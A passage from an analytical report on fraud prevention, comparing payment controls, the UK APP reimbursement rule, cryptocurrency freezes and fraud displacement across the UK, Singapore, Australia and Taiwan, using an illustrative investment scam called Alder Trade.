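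Bank transfers are harder to undo, and in Britain most arrive almost immediately. Scammers often receive them through a *money mule*, a person or account that takes in stolen money and passes it on, sometimes to a second mule. The victim's bank can question or delay the payment before it leaves. Once it has left, the receiving bank has to freeze the money before the mule moves it.

Cryptocurrency adds another step. The account manager may tell Ruth to open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, move her savings there, buy coins and send them to his address. Her bank sees only a transfer to an account in her own name. The exchange can refuse to send the coins, but nobody can reverse the transaction afterward. At most, a company that later receives the coins might agree to freeze them.

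### Cutting off card payments

The best evidence that payments are a weak point for scammers comes from two studies of card payments that long predate generative AI. In the first, the 2011 email spam study mentioned earlier, researchers bought medicines, replica watches, software and other goods from the advertised websites to see which banks collected the money. The 76 purchases that went through used only 13 banks, and three banks served the sites behind more than 95% of the spam. One registrar had also sold almost 40% of the domains, but a spammer could replace a domain in minutes for about a dollar, while a new merchant account took days or weeks.

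Several of the same researchers then studied what happened when merchants lost their accounts. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani et al., 2012) followed 40 of the networks behind these shops for two years. During that time, brand owners began making test purchases to identify the merchants' banks, then complaining to Visa or Mastercard. A bank that received a complaint had to contest it, stop the sales, or face escalating fines (Krebs on Security, 2012).

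Accounts usually went out of use within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a network that had lost an account.

| Next purchase | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

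Complaints mostly pushed merchants to another bank and did little to end sales overall. Switching still hurt merchants, because banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a merchant that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

Sellers of counterfeit software were the exception. Six of the 16 complaints about them were followed by no further successful purchases, compared with 4 of the 32 about pharmacies. These numbers are small, but they fit sellers' posts on Russian-language forums, where one reported that all the software networks had closed. A large software company had pursued every seller and every new account they opened, while the campaign against pharmacies was less thorough.

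Some surviving merchants demanded photo identification to screen out test purchases, which also drove away customers. One marketer said only about 10% of his orders were being completed. Other merchants disguised what they were selling. Nearly 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code in 2010, but by mid-2012 about 70% carried a false one. McCoy (2016) later described payment processors sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

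These results apply only partly to Alder Trade. Most of the spam merchants delivered real goods and depended on card payments from strangers. When they lost their card accounts, they tried Bitcoin and other alternatives, with little success. An account manager who has spent weeks winning Ruth's trust can talk her through a bank transfer or a cryptocurrency purchase, so losing card payments would hurt him less than it hurt the merchants.

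### Checking the payee's name

A name check compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account, and warns the customer if the two don't match. Britain's version is called Confirmation of Payee. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) ordered the six largest banking groups to adopt it, and it was in widespread use by July 2020, according to the regulator's *I’ve fallen victim to an APP scam, what should I do?* It now covers over 99% of UK payments (FF News).

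The name check works best when a scammer diverts a payment meant for someone else. A home buyer who gets a fake email with new bank details for her solicitor should see that the account belongs to someone else. The check is much less useful against Alder Trade. The scammer can open an account for a company with that name, so that the name matches, or use a mule's account and tell Ruth that the unfamiliar name belongs to a payment partner.

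British losses have moved as one would expect if name checks worked. The figures in the table come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banking trade body.

| APP losses | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted payments (false invoices, impersonation of banks, police, bosses and other organizations) | £220m | £284m | £139m |
| Payments to the person the victim meant to pay (purchase, investment, romance and advance fee scams) | £201m | £299m | £437m |

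Losses from diverted payments have halved since 2021, but name checks probably account for only part of the fall. These losses rose in the year after the largest banks introduced the checks. UK Finance thinks public campaigns and warnings during payments also helped, particularly against scammers posing as bank staff. We also can't tell how much of the growth in other scams, such as fake shops and investments, came from scammers switching methods, since those scams could have grown anyway.

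### Questioning and delaying payments

Other controls rely on signs that a payment is unusual. A bank can ask the customer what the payment is for, call her, or hold the payment while staff investigate. Phone companies have also begun sending British banks live signals that can help them notice when a customer may be on the phone with a scammer.

A bank often gets several chances to intervene. Victims of romance scams in Britain made an average of 9.7 payments in 2025, and victims of investment scams made 3.8. If Ruth's bank let her first $250 through but held the $6,000, it would prevent 96% of her loss. But small early payments make the scammer's account look familiar by the time the large one arrives.

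Bank branches provide the clearest examples of successful intervention. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their branch to pay another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside. Under a program called the Banking Protocol, a member of staff called the police, who arrested the roofers. UK Finance credits the program with preventing £58.8 million in losses in 2025 through 12,034 emergency calls, or about £4,900 per call. But branches accounted for only 6% of APP losses that year, while mobile banking, where it is harder to notice that a customer looks frightened, accounted for 52%.

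Banks also need time to investigate. *Balancing risk and trust*, by Kopra and Wilson, describes a British law that gives payment firms more time to hold suspicious outgoing payments. Firms previously had until the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, they have been able to add up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A delay gives the victim time to talk to a relative, but it also gives the scammer time to explain the delay away. The effect of the law on its own is unknown because the main evaluation of Britain's APP policies did not cover it.

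### The UK's reimbursement rule

On October 7, 2024, Britain began requiring payment firms to refund victims of APP fraud. As of June 2026, it was still the only country with such a requirement, according to Seers of Reuters. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, sets out the rule's main terms.

The victim's bank normally has to reimburse the victim within five business days, and the receiving bank then covers half. The rule protects individuals, charities and very small businesses, up to £85,000 per claim. The PSR had planned a limit of £415,000 but cut it after industry objections (The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*). The lower limit still covers more than 99% of reimbursable claims and more than 95% of their total value.

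A bank can deduct up to £100 from each refund, and it can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring specific warnings. It can do neither if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. Victims have 13 months from the payment to claim. That could be too short for investment scams, which took an average of up to 18 months to report among 594 cases handled by Refundee, a firm that represents victims.

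The rule doesn't cover foreign transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or most transfers between a customer's own accounts. If Ruth lived in Britain and sent £6,000 to Alder Trade's British bank account, she would get back at least £5,900, with each bank paying about half. If the account manager persuaded her to send the money through a cryptocurrency exchange instead, neither bank would have to reimburse her.

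### Money returned to victims

Several very different refund rates are in circulation, mainly because they leave out different losses.

| Rate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 61% | All APP losses in 2025, including those of large businesses and foreign transfers (UK Finance) |
| 65%, up from 54% | Domestic APP losses, including many that the rule doesn't cover (Frontier Economics) |
| 88% | Claims that firms judged eligible, in the rule's first year (PSR) |
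| 97% | Claims within the scope of the rule, in the PSR's later statement |

The 97% figure, from the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, applies to covered claims. The 65% figure is more relevant to a victim who doesn't know whether the rule covers her payment. That rate ranged from 21% to 94% across individual firms, partly because firms record claims differently.

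Victims got back 80% of what they lost to people impersonating banks or the police, but only 48% of what they lost to investment scams. The rule therefore gives less protection against investment scams, where fake celebrity videos matter most.

Banks returned £354 million in 2025, up from £272 million in 2024. But total losses rose by more in cash terms, so victims' unrecovered losses also rose slightly, from £212 million to £222 million.

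### Fraud prevented

A refund moves the loss from the victim to the banks, and the scammer still has the money. The rule reduces fraud only if the cost of refunds makes banks stop more payments.

UK Finance reports that the industry prevented £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, but all of that was *unauthorized* fraud, such as purchases with stolen card details, so the figure is not evidence that banks stopped people like Ruth from paying scammers.

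Frontier Economics estimated the rule's effect on APP fraud by comparing the year after the rule began with 2023. It used data from 19 payment firms and adjusted for the usual summer peak. Losses through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, were £73 million a year (21%) lower. As a share of the total value of payments, they fell by about a third.

UK Finance, however, reported that APP losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576 million. Frontier Economics explains that UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closed the claim, so its 2025 figure includes many investment scams that began before the rule. Frontier Economics instead dates a scam by when the payment was made and counts only scams reported within six months.

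This resolves some of the conflict, but probably not all of it. Excluding investment scams, personal-account losses in UK Finance's figures still rose from £278 million in 2023 to £297 million in 2025. Subtracting Frontier Economics' estimates of all personal foreign losses would change that rise to a fall of about 8%, still well short of 21%. Some of the remaining gap must come from other scams that victims were slow to report. The 21% is therefore best read as an estimate for quickly reported scams in the first year. It provides little information about investment scams, the largest category by value.

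The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison and looked at which firms improved most. Before the rule, receiving banks generally paid nothing toward refunds, and some received far more stolen money than others. In 2022, £696 of every £1 million received by Metro Bank accounts was APP fraud, compared with £44 at Santander (Electronic Payments International). After the rule, the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some made no reduction.

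The rule probably reduced fraud, though by an uncertain amount. The fall is what one would expect if making receiving banks pay led them to look harder for mule accounts, and firms told Frontier Economics that the rule had led them to strengthen their controls. Other factors may have contributed. Firms with unusually high fraud in one period tend to look more normal in the next, whatever the rules are, and mules may have moved to other banks. But a fall of more than half at all five firms is hard to explain by chance alone.

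Firms spent an estimated £44–56 million a year on extra prevention and administration. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. Their total spending on refunds did not change, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller total. However, the estimate is sensitive to how much fraud was displaced and how fraud would have changed without the rule. Frontier Economics thinks fraud would probably have grown, partly because of AI, in which case the benefit was larger.

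### Foreign transfers and cards

Scammers can avoid the new controls by asking victims to send money abroad. British APP losses through international payments rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £49.9 million in 2024 and £69.6 million in 2025. Frontier Economics puts the increase for personal accounts over the two years at £39 million.

If the rule caused all of that increase, £39 million of the £73 million reduction, or 53%, would be displaced fraud, and the net reduction would be £34 million. Frontier Economics also allows for £18 million of prevented fraud that victims would have reported too late for its data. With both adjustments, its estimate of the policy's net benefit falls to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain.

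The share displaced by foreign transfers is probably lower than 53%. More than half of the increase in international losses came in 2024, when the rule was in force for less than three months. Some banks had tightened their controls in advance, but foreign scams may also have been growing for other reasons.

There is little sign of a shift to stolen cards. Card fraud losses were almost unchanged in 2025, at £595 million, although the number of cases rose 11%. Criminals are increasingly tricking people into revealing the one-time passcodes that approve a card payment, but this trend began before the rule. However, UK Finance's card data cover only payments the cardholder did not authorize, and its APP data cover only transfers, so if Ruth willingly typed her card number into Alder Trade's website, her loss would not appear in either.

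### Cryptocurrency

British APP losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. This increase of about £94 million should not be set against the £73 million fall in APP fraud, because most firms had already included payments to exchanges in the data behind that fall. The growth also began in spring 2023, well before the rule. The figures are rough because they are scaled up to the whole market from 13 firms with 56% of payments.

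In the United States, victims reported more than $11 billion in losses involving cryptocurrency to the FBI in 2025, over half of all reported losses. American banks have no duty to refund victims of APP fraud, so scammers weren't using cryptocurrency to avoid a refund rule. It attracts them because it crosses borders quickly and victims can't reverse the payment.

The victim's bank and the exchange have the best chance of stopping such a payment. The bank can limit or delay transfers to exchanges, even when the exchange account is in the customer's own name. The exchange, unlike the bank, can see the address the customer is sending coins to and check it against addresses that earlier victims have reported. But scammers can create new addresses for free, so the exchange also needs to notice when a new customer deposits her savings and immediately transfers them out.

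Some stolen money can still be recovered because many scammers prefer *stablecoins*, tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze the tokens at a particular address, which nobody can do with Bitcoin. In June 2025, the US Justice Department asked a court to let it confiscate about $225 million in USDT, the largest stablecoin, that it had linked to investment scams. Tether, which issues USDT, had frozen the tokens in 2023.

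A freeze works only if it happens before the scammer exchanges the tokens for something else. Even after a freeze, victims may wait years for a court to decide who owns the money. The $225 million seizure was large but equals only about 2% of the cryptocurrency losses Americans reported in 2025. Wrongful freezes are also a risk, because an honest buyer may now hold the stolen tokens.

Laundering networks are harder to replace than addresses, so action against them could affect many scams at once. In October 2025, the US Treasury barred American banks from dealing with Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that it accused of laundering at least $4 billion since 2021. Telegram had already closed the channels of a Huione-linked marketplace where launderers advertised their services. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported that many of the sellers soon moved to a similar marketplace.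 As with the spam merchants' banks, closing one marketplace disrupted business, but a lasting effect would require action against its replacements as well.

British banks face the same problem on a smaller scale. They disrupted 12,438 money mules in 2025, or about one for every 20 APP cases. Reported mule activity at nine British institutions rose 16% that year, according to BioCatch, a fraud detection company that contributed to UK Finance's report. Better detection may explain some of that rise.

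### Carelessness and false claims

There is little evidence so far that mandatory refunds have made customers careless, though some critics argue that customers will stop being careful if they expect their bank to cover the loss. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the British rule, and people are unlikely to take more risks because of a rule they haven't heard of. Their behavior could change as more of them learn about it.

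Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been careful enough, but firms told Frontier Economics that this exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm used it in more than a quarter of its cases, while others never did.

An older comparison gives stronger evidence that refunds don't make people much less careful. Before the rule, many banks followed a voluntary refund code. In 2023, those banks refunded 68% of APP losses, while most others refunded 17%. Yet losses on payments covered by the code were almost four times lower on average. Banks that followed the code probably had better controls and different customers, so refunds didn't necessarily cause the difference. But if refunds made people very careless, we would expect some sign of it in these losses.

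Being scammed is unpleasant even with a refund, and 85% of victims in a PSR survey reported long-term effects. The £100 deduction gives customers a further reason for caution, though it matters much more in purchase scams, where the average loss is £671, than in a £50,000 investment scam.

A dishonest customer could also send money to an accomplice and claim to be a victim. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value for this reason, but that counts only the false claims they could prove, and a few firms suspect that the true number has risen. Even if false claims were ten times as common, they would make up about 5% of the total. That would be roughly £9 million of the £173 million that firms refunded in the first year, a real cost but a small one compared with the refunds to genuine victims.

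### The cost of wrongly blocked payments

Holding suspicious payments may cause more harm to honest customers than dishonest customers cause. In 2022, APP fraud made up between 30 and 180 of every million payments received at the five banks with published figures. If 100 in every million payments are scams, and a bank's system holds 80% of them along with 0.1% of honest payments, it would hold 80 scams and about 1,000 honest payments per million, or about 12.5 honest payments for each scam.

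Holding payments could still be worthwhile. The average APP payment in 2025 was about £1,110, so if a hold prevents the loss, the system breaks even when it costs each honest customer about £89. A phone call or a few hours' wait usually costs less than that, but a delay that makes someone miss the deadline for buying a house could cost far more. Banks should therefore question many payments, hold fewer and refuse very few.

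Frontier Economics found that the extra checks fell mainly on higher-risk payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges or abroad, and saw no clear sign that people were using Faster Payments less. But it had no count of honest payments that banks stopped, or of honest customers who lost their accounts because they looked like mules. Payment volumes wouldn't reveal such problems, because even a thousand wrongly held payments in every million would barely change the total.

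Publishing those counts would be useful because the refund rule now makes banks pay for scams they miss, while customers bear most of the harm when a bank stops a legitimate payment.

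## Whether total fraud falls or only moves

Spammers who lost cheap .cn domains bought .ru ones, scam ads shifted from Taiwan to other countries, and some British fraud may have moved to foreign transfers. How much fraud moves depends mainly on how easily scammers can replace what they lost, how many suppliers will still serve them, and whether the same rule applies everywhere.

### What determines displacement

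Scammers can easily replace domains and AI models that write text, because substitutes cost little compared with a scam's takings. Ways of collecting money are harder to replace. Losing a bank account also delays the scammer, and a victim who was about to pay may reconsider in the meantime.

The number of suppliers matters because a scammer needs only one willing to sell. If nine out of ten registrars check buyers strictly, scammers can go to the tenth. The nine registrars' checks may still help, since browsers and email services can treat the tenth's domains with more suspicion. That works poorly if the remaining supplier also has many honest customers, as Facebook does.

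A rule that covers one country leaves the scammer's other markets open. For example, chips made counterfeit bank cards hard to use in Britain, so criminals typically used them in countries without chip technology. As more countries adopted chips, British losses to counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2021, according to UK Finance. That fall came before generative AI was in wide use, and losses were again £4.7 million in 2025. Losses from stolen card details used online or by phone were slightly lower in 2025 than in 2016, so there is little sign that criminals switched to this kind of fraud in that decade. They may have switched before 2016, though, because counterfeit card fraud had been falling since 2008.

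### Displacement in ordinary crime

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly in crimes such as burglary and theft. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder to commit, for example with better locks or lighting. The review also examined the opposite of displacement, *diffusion of benefits*, in which crime falls in places or categories the measure didn't target.

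Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 allowed some check for displacement or diffusion. These contained 574 separate checks, and two reviewers independently recorded whether each was consistent with either effect. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. In 13 studies with enough data to estimate the overall result, displacement tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime.

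The 26% is the share of checks that found any sign of displacement, large or small, not the share of prevented crime that moved. One project could contribute several checks. Evaluators can find displacement only where they look, so a study of neighboring streets would miss a thief who had switched to another city. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which hosts the evaluations, recommends using the numbers only as a general guide.

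*Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (European Crime Prevention Network, 2022) gives one reason why crime often doesn't move elsewhere. Much crime depends on a convenient place, such as an industrial estate that empties after closing time, and many offenders give up when an easy target becomes difficult.

This reasoning probably applies to some online fraud. Novices on cybercrime forums may lose interest when their tricks for getting around refusals stop working. The reasoning applies much less to a compound with hundreds of workers and a building to pay for. The workers don't need to travel to reach new victims, and an advertising platform's software may even find victims for them automatically. We should therefore expect more displacement in organized investment fraud than in burglary, but we can't tell from the review how much more.

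Diffusion can happen online too. In a trial in Singapore, police gave banks details of accounts linked to scams. For every account on the list, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). UK Finance reports that sharing intelligence with a major platform improved its detection of fraudulent ads by 30%. Neither figure measures fraud prevented, but both suggest that a defense at one company can help at another.

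### National totals

Unlike a single bank's or platform's figures, a national total includes fraud that moves between channels within the country, but it excludes fraud that moves abroad. The table draws on the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) for Australia, and UK Finance. All the figures cover fraud committed with or without AI. The countries count different things, so only the trends are worth comparing.

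| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, scam cases | 23,933 | 31,728 | 46,563 | 51,501 | 37,308 |
| Singapore, scam losses | S$632m | S$661m | S$652m | S$1,112m | S$913m |
| Australia, scam losses | A$1.8bn | A$3.1bn | A$2.7bn | A$2.0bn | A$2.2bn |
| UK, APP cases | 195,996 | 207,372 | 232,427 | 231,474 | 248,070 |
| UK, APP losses | £583m | £485m | £460m | £484m | £576m |
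| UK, all payment fraud losses | £1,314m | £1,212m | £1,168m | £1,228m | £1,280m |

#### Singapore

Scam cases in Singapore fell 28% in 2025. The first half of 2026 had 16,821 cases, 14% fewer than a year earlier. Even so, 2025 had more cases than 2022.

The fall in losses is less certain. Four cases accounted for S$237.9 million of the 2024 total, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025). Without them, 2024 losses would have been about S$875 million, less than in 2025. Removing the largest cases from only one year is unfair, but it shows how much a few victims can affect the trend.

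Later revisions can also shrink a reported fall. Police first put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million (MustShareNews, *Scam cases in S'pore drop by 26% in first half of 2025*, 2025), but their 2026 brief gives S$500.2 million. The brief puts losses for the first half of 2026 at S$410.6 million, 18% below the revised 2025 figure. If the 2026 figure is revised up by the same proportion, the fall will shrink to 10%.

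Some fraud in Singapore changed form. Cases in which scammers posed as government officials more than doubled in 2025, while online shopping scams fell 43%. In the first half of 2026, the impersonation cases fell and shopping scams rose. Scammers also found other ways to collect money. In at least 131 cases in 2025, victims handed over gold bars, which are harder to trace than bank transfers, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026). But total cases fell by more than 14,000 that year, so most of the scams that disappeared were not replaced by other types within Singapore.

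It is hard to say which measure deserves the credit. Singapore issued anti-scam codes for large platforms in June 2024. In the second half of 2025, it gave police the power to restrict the bank accounts of victims who still believed their scammers, began cutting off money mules' banking and phone services, and introduced caning for scammers.

Police suggest that the platform codes have worked, because cases on the platforms covered fell 36.5% in 2025, compared with 28% for all scams. But in the first half of 2026, cases on these platforms fell 14.1%, slightly less than total cases did. Scams that began with a phone call halved, which accounted for more than half of the fall in total cases.

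#### Australia

Reported losses in Australia fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024, then rose 7.8% in 2025. They were still 29.7% below the 2022 peak, according to the ACCC, the regulator that runs the National Anti-Scam Centre. Reports fell slightly in 2025, from 494,732 to 481,523, but reports involving a loss rose 11%.

Data from Scamwatch, the center's reporting service, look much like displacement. Losses from scams that began with a phone call fell by A$34.7 million in 2025, while losses from online contact rose by A$28.4 million. Reports of scam texts fell 62%, but losses from texts rose from A$14.0 million to A$17.9 million. Together, the increases in online and text losses were almost as large as the fall in phone losses. However, different scammers could be behind the increases, and online fraud might have grown anyway.

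The national figure combines five sources, some of which changed. A data-sharing body for banks stopped disclosing which banks contribute, so the center can't tell how much of the rise in its figures comes from new members, and duplicates became harder to remove. The financial regulator's figure rose 45%, partly because the regulator simplified its reporting form.

A survey avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on victims coming forward. Australia's statistics bureau estimated that 596,600 people experienced a scam in the year to June 2025, about 80,000 fewer than the year before. Most of the decline was in phishing, so losses from other scams could still have risen. Australia's main anti-scam law can't explain the earlier fall in losses, because Parliament passed it in February 2025 and a year later the government had not yet designated the industries it would cover.

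#### Taiwan

Taiwan's monthly figures show the steepest fall.

| Month | Cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 19,590 | NT$13.11bn |
| July 2025 | 15,177 | NT$8.14bn |
| November 2025 | about 13,000 | NT$5.99bn |
| June 2026 | over 11,000 | over NT$4.7bn |

The 2024 and July 2025 figures come from the broadcaster TVBS, the November figures from the Taiwan Stock Exchange (TWSE), and the 2026 figures from Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau. By August 2026, monthly fraud losses were 71% lower than two years earlier, according to *數字會說話！「打詐有成」兩年財損狂降71% 一頁式購物暴增733%成新威脅* (魯, 2026).

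Losses to fake investments fell 89% over those two years, while losses to online posts and single-page shops rose by the 733% mentioned earlier. That rise started from a very small base, and these scams still make up only about 9% of losses. On these figures, monthly losses to them grew by roughly NT$0.3 billion while total monthly losses fell by about NT$9.3 billion. Even if all of that growth was displaced fraud, it equals only about 3% of the reduction. This doesn't count the scam ads that moved abroad.

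Comparisons with earlier years are misleading. Under the old counting method, Taiwan recorded about 37,000 cases and NT$8.9 billion in losses in 2023 (Taipei Times). The new dashboard shows larger losses for August 2024 alone. Police also changed their definition of a recorded crime in September 2024. Recorded frauds in New Taipei then rose sixfold, from 3,233 in the first half of 2024 to 19,557 in the first half of 2025, according to 新北市政府警察局's *114年1-6月新北市詐欺犯罪概況* (2025), a bulletin from the city's police. August 2024 was the dashboard's first month, so we can't tell whether it was unusually bad.

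Taiwan's anti-fraud law took effect on July 31, 2024, and gave duties to banks, phone companies and online platforms at the same time (Taichung police report). Bank staff also stopped more payments at the counter, blocking NT$10.4 billion in the first 11 months of 2025, compared with NT$7.6 billion in all of 2023 (National Immigration Agency). The advertising rules probably contributed to the fall in investment fraud, but any of these other measures might have contributed too.

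The improvement may not last. In November 2026, Taichung's police said fake investment cases had recently been increasing. Reports of scams on Google and Meta also rose in each quarter of 2026, which the financial regulator attributed to a busy stock market and better detection, according to 三立新聞網's *詐騙通報激增2萬件！金管會：與台股熱絡有關* (2026).

#### The United Kingdom

British payment fraud has not clearly fallen. Total losses were almost the same in 2025 as in 2021, and the number of cases rose from 3.1 million to 4.1 million, mostly because of stolen card details. The refund rule probably reduced some APP fraud, even though the published total went up.

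The British figures also change after publication. In 2025, UK Finance reported that APP cases had fallen 20% in 2024, which it attributed to better detection and public awareness (Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025)). In the 2026 edition of the same data, the fall for 2024 is 0.4%.

### Why no single measure gets the credit

Fraud can fall in several countries for a shared reason, such as police action against the syndicates. China Daily's *Telecom, online fraud cases continue to fall, but vigilance urged* (2026) reports that China's online fraud cases fell year on year for eight months in a row from October 2025, so some of the decline in Singapore and Taiwan might have happened without their new rules. However, losses in Japan's main category of organized fraud nearly doubled in 2025, to ¥142.3 billion, according to *Fake Police Scams Double in Japan as Financial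 Losses from Fraud Soar*. Some of that could be fraud pushed out of other countries, but the Japanese figures don't show where it came from.

Regional totals are too large and too imprecise to show whether fraud fell or only moved. The United Nations estimates that scams cost the Asia-Pacific region up to $114.1 billion in 2025 (中央社's *聯合國：亞太地區2025年詐騙損失最高估達3.7兆元* (2026)). Singapore's losses were less than 1% of that. If all the fraud that disappeared from Singapore had moved to its neighbors, the change would be too small to notice.

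Even with perfect data, we couldn't divide the credit neatly, because the factors in the takings formula multiply. Suppose advertising rules cut attempts by 30%, and bank checks cut the share of payments that clear by 20%. Together they cut takings by 44%. The advertising rules account for 30 points of that reduction if we count them first, but only 24 if we count the bank checks first. To estimate what each adds, a government would need to introduce the two measures at different times or in different places, and compare the results with places that had neither.

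### A worked comparison

The formula can still show how much displacement matters. All inputs in this example are assumed for illustration. The example starts with the earlier Alder Trade campaign, which takes in $180,000 from a million attempts.

Each row of the table applies one defense, which reduces one factor in the formula. The percentages are assumptions, and the dollar amounts are calculated from them. The assumed reduction for ads is close to Meta's best test result, and the one for payments is close to the estimate for Britain's refund rule. The other reductions have no comparable measurement to support them.

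| Layer | Gross reduction (assumed) | Gross fall in takings | Net fall if 30% moves everywhere (assumed) | Share that moves if it varies by layer (assumed) | Net fall if it varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 10% | $18,000 | $12,600 | 80% | $3,600 |
| Domains | 50% | $90,000 | $63,000 | 95% | $4,500 |
| Advertising | 30% | $54,000 | $37,800 | 70% | $16,200 |
| Phone networks | 15% | $27,000 | $18,900 | 60% | $10,800 |
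| Payments | 20% | $36,000 | $25,200 | 30% | $25,200 |

If the same share of fraud moves elsewhere under every defense, the ranking depends only on the gross reduction, and domain defenses come first by a wide margin. If the share varies, domain defenses drop to fourth and the payment defense rises from third to first, although the payment defense is the same in both cases.

In this example, advertising controls beat payment controls if less than about 53% of the fraud they block moves elsewhere. An advertising rule that covered many countries might keep the share that low, but a rule in one country might not. Domain controls would beat payment controls only if less than 72% of the fraud they block moved, which seems unlikely given what happened with .cn and Freenom.

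The AI model defense comes last in the final column partly because of the assumed 10%. Suppose instead that the fake video of the presenter brings in a third of the takings, as in the earlier example, and that every major video tool refuses to make it. The gross fall would be $60,000, and the AI model defense would beat the payments defense if less than 58% of that fraud moved. The result would depend largely on how good the open-weight video tools were.

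Combining defenses also helps, because fraud that avoids one may still face another. An investment scam that moves from ads to ordinary posts still has to collect money. With the varying shares, advertising checks and payment checks together would cut takings by about $39,000. If Alder Trade's costs stayed at $120,000, its profit would fall from $60,000 to about $21,000, which might be low enough for it to quit. An estimate that assumes a fixed displacement share leaves out that possibility, so it may understate the combined effect of several modest defenses.

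### The layers compared

The gross reductions in the final table measure different things, such as web pages, ads, calls and money, so a larger percentage doesn't necessarily mean a defense prevents more fraud. The evidence on payments is the strongest because the independent evaluation published by the Payment Systems Regulator measured money lost across many firms. The research on domains provides good evidence about displacement, but most of it predates generative AI.

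| Layer | Strength of evidence | Gross reduction | Known displacement | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model refusals | Weak on fraud prevented; tests measure only what models will write | Unknown | Scammers switch to other models, including open-weight ones; share unknown | Refused requests, especially for security training and scam education; current rate unknown |
| AI provider controls | Weak; mostly companies' own cases | About 96% fewer new Outsider pages, after Google, the FBI and phone companies all acted | Banned users often return; share unknown | Identity checks and less privacy |
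| Domains and hosting | Moderate; mostly older | Nearly 100% of new .cn spam domains | Close to total for .cn and Freenom | Identity checks; lost websites and email after mistaken suspensions |
| Advertising | Moderate; internal tests and government counts | Up to 29% in Meta's tests; 94–99% in Taiwan's counts, alongside other measures | Ads moved to other countries; share unknown | Verification; number of honest businesses excluded unknown |
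| Phone networks | Weak to moderate; several measures overlap | Share of UK phone users getting suspicious calls fell from 42% to 37%; Singapore text scams fell 64% from an unusually bad quarter | Moves to mobile numbers and messaging apps likely; share unknown | Mostly small: hidden numbers and "Unverified" labels |
| Payments | Strongest, but no control group | 21% of quickly reported UK APP losses | Up to 53% through foreign transfers, probably less | Delayed or refused payments and closed accounts; numbers unpublished |

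## Who should prevent fraud and who should pay for it

Preventing fraud and paying for it are separate duties, and a law can give them to different companies. For example, a bank can refund a scam victim even when an advertising platform could have stopped the scam more cheaply.

A law can also require a company to refund the victim first and leave the question of who finally bears the loss for later. In one Polish case, a woman was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details and lost about €700, and her bank refused to refund her because it thought she had been grossly negligent. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) held that negligence did not excuse the bank from refunding her immediately. The bank could try to recover the money from her afterward, but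 it would have to prove gross negligence. The ruling covers only unauthorized payments, so it would not help someone like Ruth, who sent the money herself.

### Tests for assigning responsibility

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the *least-cost avoider*, the party able to prevent it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents.

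For fraud, the comparison has to include the burden on honest customers and the fraud that moves elsewhere. Suppose a platform checks the license of everyone who wants to advertise investments. Each check costs $20, and there are 50 honest advertisers for every fraudulent one like Alder Trade, so catching Alder Trade costs $1,020. Its campaign would have taken in $180,000. If 70% of that fraud moves elsewhere, the checks prevent a net $54,000 of fraud, at a cost of about 2 cents per dollar prevented.

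The victims' banks could instead phone customers about suspicious payments. Each call costs $10, including the customer's time, and banks make 12.5 calls to honest customers for every call to a victim. Reaching Alder Trade's 30 victims would therefore cost about $4,050. If half of them listened and 30% of the prevented fraud moved elsewhere, the calls would reduce fraud by a net $63,000, at a cost of about 6 cents per dollar of reduction.

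These inputs are assumptions, but they show a problem with looking for a single least-cost avoider. The platform's check is cheaper than the banks' calls, but $126,000 of fraud gets past it, and the calls would still be worth making to reduce that loss. It makes more sense to give a duty to every company whose precautions cost less than the additional fraud they prevent.

A company that can see the deception can usually prevent fraud more cheaply than one that can't. The platform can examine the fake video, while Ruth's bank sees only an unusual payment. But a company that is liable only for fraud it notices has a reason not to look. The law should therefore consider what a company could reasonably have found, as well as what it knew.

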